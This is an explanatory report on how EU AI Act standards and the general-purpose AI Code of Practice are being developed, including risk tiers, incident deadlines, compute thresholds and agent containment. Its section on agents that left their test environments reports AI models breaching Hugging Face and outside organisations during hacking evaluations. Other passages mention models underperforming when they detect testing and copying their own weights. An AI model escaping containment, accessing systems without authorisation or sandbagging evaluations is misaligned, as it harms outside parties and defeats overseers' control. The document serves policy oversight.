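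The measures most disadvantage people outside the small group. Suppose a consumer organisation notices at the enquiry that a draft on accuracy doesn't require tests with older users. If the national bodies vote in favour, the draft can be published without that requirement. Once the Commission cites the standard, providers can rely on it until a corrected edition replaces it. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and point out that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The open enquiry protects the right to comment, but comments have less influence if nobody has to act on them before publication.

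Even with these measures, the boards aimed to have the standards ready only by the end of 2026, but the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August that year. The EU therefore postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. According to the recitals, the reasons were the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

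Providers had a fair complaint about the old date. They would have had to prove that they met broad requirements before anyone had agreed on a method, and authorities in different countries might have judged them differently. But the delay also shows how much the Act's timetable depends on a committee of volunteers and company employees. When the committee fell behind, people applying for jobs and loans lost 16 months of legal protection. There is no evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose, though companies that employ some of the drafters benefit from a later start.

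The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and they leave little time to finish them. The first standard, EN 18286, took 349 days from the opening of its public enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft that enters its enquiry after 18 December 2026 would not be cited before the first duties apply. Skipping the formal vote would save some time.

The amendment also clarifies that if a provider has sold at least one unit of a type and model before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change triggers all the duties. A provider that knows its hiring software treats some applicants unfairly may therefore have a reason not to fix it, much as makers of medical devices may put off a correction to avoid a new submission. Someone will have to decide whether retraining counts as a design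 change.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its work up to standard. The enquiry on the draft opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' sales page, *prEN 18286* (2026). CEN and CENELEC did not use the shortcut here, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation, in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

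The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI that could have saved JTC 21 time, and decided it was unsuitable because its aims and concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. A management standard can define risk as whatever threatens the organisation's objectives. If a bank wrongly refused a loan, the risk under that definition would be the bank's lost interest, whereas the Act's focus is the effect on the applicant.

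BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body, sets the requirements of Article 17, the Act's article on quality management, beside two existing standards. The examples in the second column are for a company that sells hiring software:

| What Article 17 requires | Example | ISO 9001 (general quality management) | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Decide when a retrained version needs a new assessment | Not covered | Not covered |
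| Design, checking and validation of each AI system | Test the ranking on applications that were not in the training data | General rules for making products | Rules for processes, with controls the company can select |
| Data management | Record where past applications came from and who labelled them | Not covered | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring after sale | Check whether rankings get worse for some applicants | Not covered | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
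| Reporting of serious incidents | Set out who decides that an incident is serious, and who reports it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Communication with authorities and assessors | Name the person who answers their questions | Not covered | Not covered |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it gains if companies believe they need another standard. But the Commission had independently reached the same conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001.

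EN 18286 applies to every sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and is part of a larger set of standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation and contributed to the text, expects EN 18286 to give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). Those safeguards will depend on the rest of the set because EN 18286, like IEC 62304 for medical software, governs how a company works. A provider could follow it and still sell software that ranks applicants badly.

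The Commission's checklist calls for requirements on a product's design and properties rather than on the company or its competence. Article 17 is about the company, so no standard for it could follow that advice.

### The nine areas still missing

When the Commission cited EN 18286, it had not yet cited a standard for the other nine areas in its request: risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Most of these areas concern the system itself, so a provider would look to their standards for a test or a limit.

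Some EU product laws let manufacturers certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Suppose such a law applies to a toy robot with a learned model that stops its wheels when it detects a child's fingers. Under the amended AI Act, its maker can self-certify only by also following cited standards, or common specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. EN 18286 does not count towards this because it covers quality management, which is a duty of the provider and falls under a different section from the system requirements. If the missing standards are not ready by August 2028, the toy maker will have to pay an outside assessor.

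### One limit for every use

The standard for robustness shows why the work is slow. A system is robust if it continues to perform well when conditions get worse, such as when a camera has to work in poor light. The easiest rule to check would be a fixed limit. Suppose JTC 21 allowed a face recognition system to make one false match in every 10,000 comparisons in good light, and let that rate double in poor light. Two customers then buy the same system to look for people they have banned:

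| | Office building | Stadium |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors per day | 200 | 50,000 |
| People on the banned list | 5 | 1,000 |
| Comparisons per day | 1,000 | 50 million |
| False matches per day, good light | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| False matches per day, poor light | 0.2 | 10,000 |

The office's guards would stop an innocent visitor about once every ten days in good light and once every five in poor light, while the stadium's guards would stop thousands at every game. The limit would have to be one in 50 million to reduce the stadium's false matches to one a day. A system tuned that strictly would also miss more of the people who are on the list, so using the same limit at the office would needlessly weaken its protection.

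These two customers use the same measurement, but a limit on false matches is meaningless for hiring software, where a disturbance might be an unusual CV layout, or for a medical device, where it might be a new scanner.

JTC 21 could instead require each provider to choose a limit and justify it. That would suit every use, but as with UL 4600, providers could accept very different risks. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

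Standards could also set limits one sector at a time. The amendment requires the Commission to request standards that help companies meet the AI Act and existing product laws together, so a medical device standard could include numerical limits specific to those devices. According to the recitals, these sector standards should build on the general standards that the Commission has already cited, so they cannot come first. They also will not help with hiring software, which no EU product law covers.

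Technical analysis cannot settle some of the limits. ASME's committee could calculate the thickness of a boiler plate from the strength of steel, but no similar calculation can determine how much more often hiring software should be allowed to reject qualified women than qualified men. Anjinho wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the protection of safety and fundamental rights. Those choices make it more important to know who sits on the committee.

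### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and open up the committee's minutes and working documents.

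The Commission replied that it had no official statistics on whom the experts represent. It pointed to a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a consultant who works for a technology company might answer the questionnaire as an independent. Suppose 45 of 100 experts are company employees and 15 of the other 55 are consultants with corporate clients. Companies would then pay 60 of the 100, even though more than half said they were outside industry. Headcount is also a poor guide to who does the drafting, since a large company can afford to send people to every meeting.

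Groups outside industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on drafts (*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). EU grants help pay for this work, but they also have to cover these groups' work on standards in other subjects. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million.

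The Commission also defended industry's role on the grounds that companies have much of the technical expertise and are the main users of the standards. These reasons justify giving companies seats, but they do not explain why the public is not allowed to know who fills them.

Outsiders cannot settle the argument, because the membership is confidential. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it could not release the member list and minutes because of data protection and copyright. The list on the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation unless it is in the official minutes or they have consent. ANSI, by contrast, requires its committees to classify members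 by business interest, and the Hydrolevel case showed how much those interests can matter.

The Commission's officials therefore review standards without being able to tell from the committee's records who employs the people who wrote them. They can still judge the text, but they might read a lenient clause more carefully if they knew that four of the five people who wrote it worked for companies it would benefit.

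Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) presents the outcome as a call for openness.

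The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it did not establish whether industry dominates JTC 21. It also does not oblige CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, to publish anything, though a change in the law could. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation governing European standardisation. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes the proposal as aiming to speed up the work and give smaller companies more representation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology.

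### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies sell EN 18286, as they do most of their standards. The German standards body, DIN (2026), lists the draft from €149.80. One standard at that price for each of the ten areas would cost a provider about €1,500, which is little compared with the cost of compliance. The price matters more to a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the employer's software was supposed to do.

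The American activist Carl Malamud brought this question to the EU's highest court. His organisation, Public.Resource.Org, and an Irish group called Right to Know had asked the Commission for harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the standards "form part of EU law" because of their legal effects. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

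The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after it has cited them. On this reading, people gained a right to request EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, too late to influence the text. Disclosure on request is also less convenient than the free online access proposed in the US bill on standards cited in law, and CEN and CENELEC can still sell copies.

The Commission argues that drafts, minutes and agendas are not law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. European Ombudsman Anjinho was less sure. She pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to documents from the drafting process. Minutes can show why a committee chose one wording over another, which would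 help anyone who later has to interpret the text.

### Who decides what the words mean

JTC 21 writes the standards, but several other bodies can interpret them. The Commission publishes guidelines on the Act, and by 1 August 2027 it must issue guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety laws. National authorities decide whether companies in their own countries comply. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The duties on the models themselves rest on a code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

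Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 300 applicants over a weekend. The provider follows EN 18286, decides this was not a serious incident and does not report it. The national authority disagrees. Because of the presumption of conformity, the authority has to show that the provider's procedures did not meet the Act, and the provider can challenge the authority's decision in court.

If the result of a case depends on what a harmonised standard means, the national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final. The Court claimed this power in 2016 in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over crushed stone supplied for a building in Ireland. It reasoned that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. The same ruling requires the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

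A reference to the Court usually takes more than a year, and the provider may retrain its software several times while it waits. If JTC 21 disagrees with the Court's interpretation, it can revise the standard, but the new wording creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

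## General-purpose AI models and agents

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed use that a standard can refer to, unlike a stop-sign detector, which has one task, or hiring software, which has a stated purpose. One customer may use the model to translate recipes and another to look for security flaws in a bank's software. Many companies also run these models as agents, which means they give a model a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and let it carry out the steps itself.

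This takes away much of what earlier standards relied on. A carmaker can restrict a system to dry motorways in daylight, but nobody can write a useful operational design domain for a model that may work on any task on any computer. The developer also finds out what the model can do only by testing it after training, and the answer depends on how the testers use it. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 40 of 100 exercises when it has one attempt at each. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, three attempts would raise its success rate to:

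1 − 0.6³ = 78%

Real attempts at the same exercise are not independent, so the gain would probably be smaller. But better tools or more computing time could increase the gain, and customers may find such improvements after release. Tests can also understate a model's abilities if the model detects that it is being tested and performs worse.

### A code in place of a standard

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. These companies must assess and reduce that risk. Until a harmonised standard covers these duties, the companies can rely on a code of practice.

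Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission appointed the experts, and nine of them led the safety chapter over nine months. Zacherl (2025), one of the nine, reproduces the full text in *Code of Practice*. Outsiders therefore know who wrote the Code, which they do not for the AI Act's harmonised standards. However, national standards bodies did not vote on the text.

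The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

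### Risk tiers that each company sets

Under the safety chapter, each company writes a framework for managing systemic risks. The company must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far.

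Before release, the company tests the model, estimates the risks, adds a safety margin and decides whether the resulting risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must reduce it before proceeding. The company then explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must include the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. The report resembles a safety case, and, as with UL 4600, the company chooses what level of risk to accept.

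Suppose two companies test their models on the same 100 practice break-ins. One sets its tier at 50 successes and the other at 80, and each leaves a safety margin of ten, so they must add safeguards at 40 and 70 successes. A model that succeeds 60 times would need added safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Both companies could comply with the Code if they justified their tiers.

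The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final version had less detail on these frameworks than earlier drafts, which left companies unsure what to include. The firm suggested that the Commission might hope the industry will converge on common requirements. The Code's definitions encourage this, since "best practice" means whatever providers accept as best at the time. But the Code requires tests to be "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice.

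Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. If a company searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can proceed without them but must account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Testers also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations.

### Updates and incident reports

A company must review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it. For its most capable models, it must generally send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The 12-month and six-month intervals are shorter than the two years between editions of the ASME boiler code.

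The Code itself has no such schedule, so companies could keep their documents current while following outdated rules for writing them. The experts who led the safety chapter wanted the Commission to review it regularly, such as every two years, and to allow emergency updates in exceptional cases.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
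|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including what inputs the model received and which safeguards failed. The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly may get more time.

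### Interpreting Commitment 8

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) explains how to interpret it. The document concentrates on Measure 8.1, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification. That measure divides responsibility into four parts: overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that the risk management is adequate.

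The analysis uses three common methods of legal interpretation. A literal reading starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, a systematic reading looks at the surrounding text and related laws, and a teleological reading looks at the purpose. For example, a company might make its head of research responsible for monitoring the risks that research creates. Read literally, Measure 8.1 might allow this, because it lets companies allocate responsibilities to suit their structure. But the surrounding text describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient, and that arrangement separates the two jobs. The purpose also supports separating them, since people are poor judges of their own work. Uber's self-driving division had combined similar jobs before the Tempe crash.

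The Commission's report also compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a checklist. These are recommendations, so a company can still defend a different arrangement. They came more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models.

### Agents that left their test environments

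On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

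According to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach. It filed no formal report on the separate RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains that the EU AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents might not be (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*).

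The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies (dpa-AFX, 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

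In November, the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

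### Whether the research exemption applies

The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the dispute over whether the Act applies, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives more detail. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly does not cover testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not police tests as such, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

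Scannell has the stronger argument on the Act's literal wording. The Commission's case rests more on the Act's purpose, because a law against large-scale harm would be weak if it ignored harm that had already reached outside companies. But under the official's reading, two laboratories could use equally poor test environments and, awkwardly, only the one whose agent hit a company with European customers would come under the Act. The regulator could therefore act only after containment had failed.

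Bloomberg's sources described another theory, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under it, the AI Office could examine containment before an escape, but the theory conflicts more directly with the exemption. The Code helps the Commission somewhat, because both companies signed it and it covers a model's whole life, including development before release. It also lists isolated test environments among the security measures. But a voluntary commitment cannot extend the Act, so a court may have to decide what the exemption means.

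### A threshold that goes stale

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The figure is easy to check against a company's records, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If that rate holds from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, the threshold changes its meaning like this:

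| August | Operations needed to match a model that took 10²⁵ in 2024 | Operations needed in 2024 to match what 10²⁵ now buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 4.6 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

By 2026, training a model takes 1/36 of the computing that an equally capable model needed in 2024. A developer could therefore stay just under the EU's computing threshold and still train a far more capable model than was possible below it in 2024. To keep covering models with the same abilities, the EU would have to divide the threshold by six every year.

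The experts who wrote the safety chapter worried instead that the threshold would cover too many models. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. They warned that as computing gets cheaper, hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years, most of them well behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

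Raising the threshold could exclude some leading models, though. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A tenfold increase would have removed the presumption from those models. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it has given the Scientific Panel's 60 experts the job of alerting it to systemic risks. The Code's experts also suggested thresholds based on capabilities and a quick way for companies to contest the presumption. Training compute also doesn't account for anything a customer adds later, such as better tools or more time for an agent to work.

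### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model instead of the computing used to build it. On 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to move each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

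Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a sentence and gives the next three words, as they turn out, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is:

(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4

A perplexity of four means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Unlike a count of training operations, perplexity would reflect gains in training efficiency, because a better-trained model would predict better however little computing its training used.

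Kaplan published Anthropic's figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could blend the model's predictions with random guesses until each of the three probabilities roughly halved. Perplexity would double to 8, but the model would still rank the possible words in the same order, so a program that always picked the top word would behave the same.

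Kaplan also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. An agent rewarded for finding security flaws can become much better at finding them without becoming better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity could be useful as one warning sign among several, but a company that relied on it alone could meet the limit and still release a dangerous agent.

### Standards for agents

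Standards bodies have only begun to deal with agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support voluntary, industry-led standards for agents that operate securely and work with one another's systems. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terms, defines an agent broadly enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner, so it is of little use for a model that can write and run its own software.

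None of the ten areas in the European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC is specific to agents. On 16 November 2026, the AI Act Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for its advice (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*).

The time it takes to develop a standard is a reason both to start now and to wait. An ISO/IEC project registered in December 2026 would normally have until December 2029 to reach its approval stage. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a given amount of it would by then achieve what takes 216 times as much today, so a test of ability written at the start could be useless by publication. The Code describes the best methods for making these models safe as "an evolving challenge", but its experts think the safety chapter could be a starting point for global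 standards.

Supporters of faster action can point to the incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts warned that many may go unreported. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing a company used and how its models scored in tests. Shared formats for test results and incident records would make verification easier and would not go out of date each time a model improved.

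Early standards could also cover containment. The Therac-20's independent circuits stopped the beam whatever its software did, and a test environment with no physical connection to the internet would similarly limit an agent, however capable it became. Some tests need outside connections, for instance to download software. A standard could require approval of each connection by someone outside the test team, and a separate system that records the traffic and can cut the connection.
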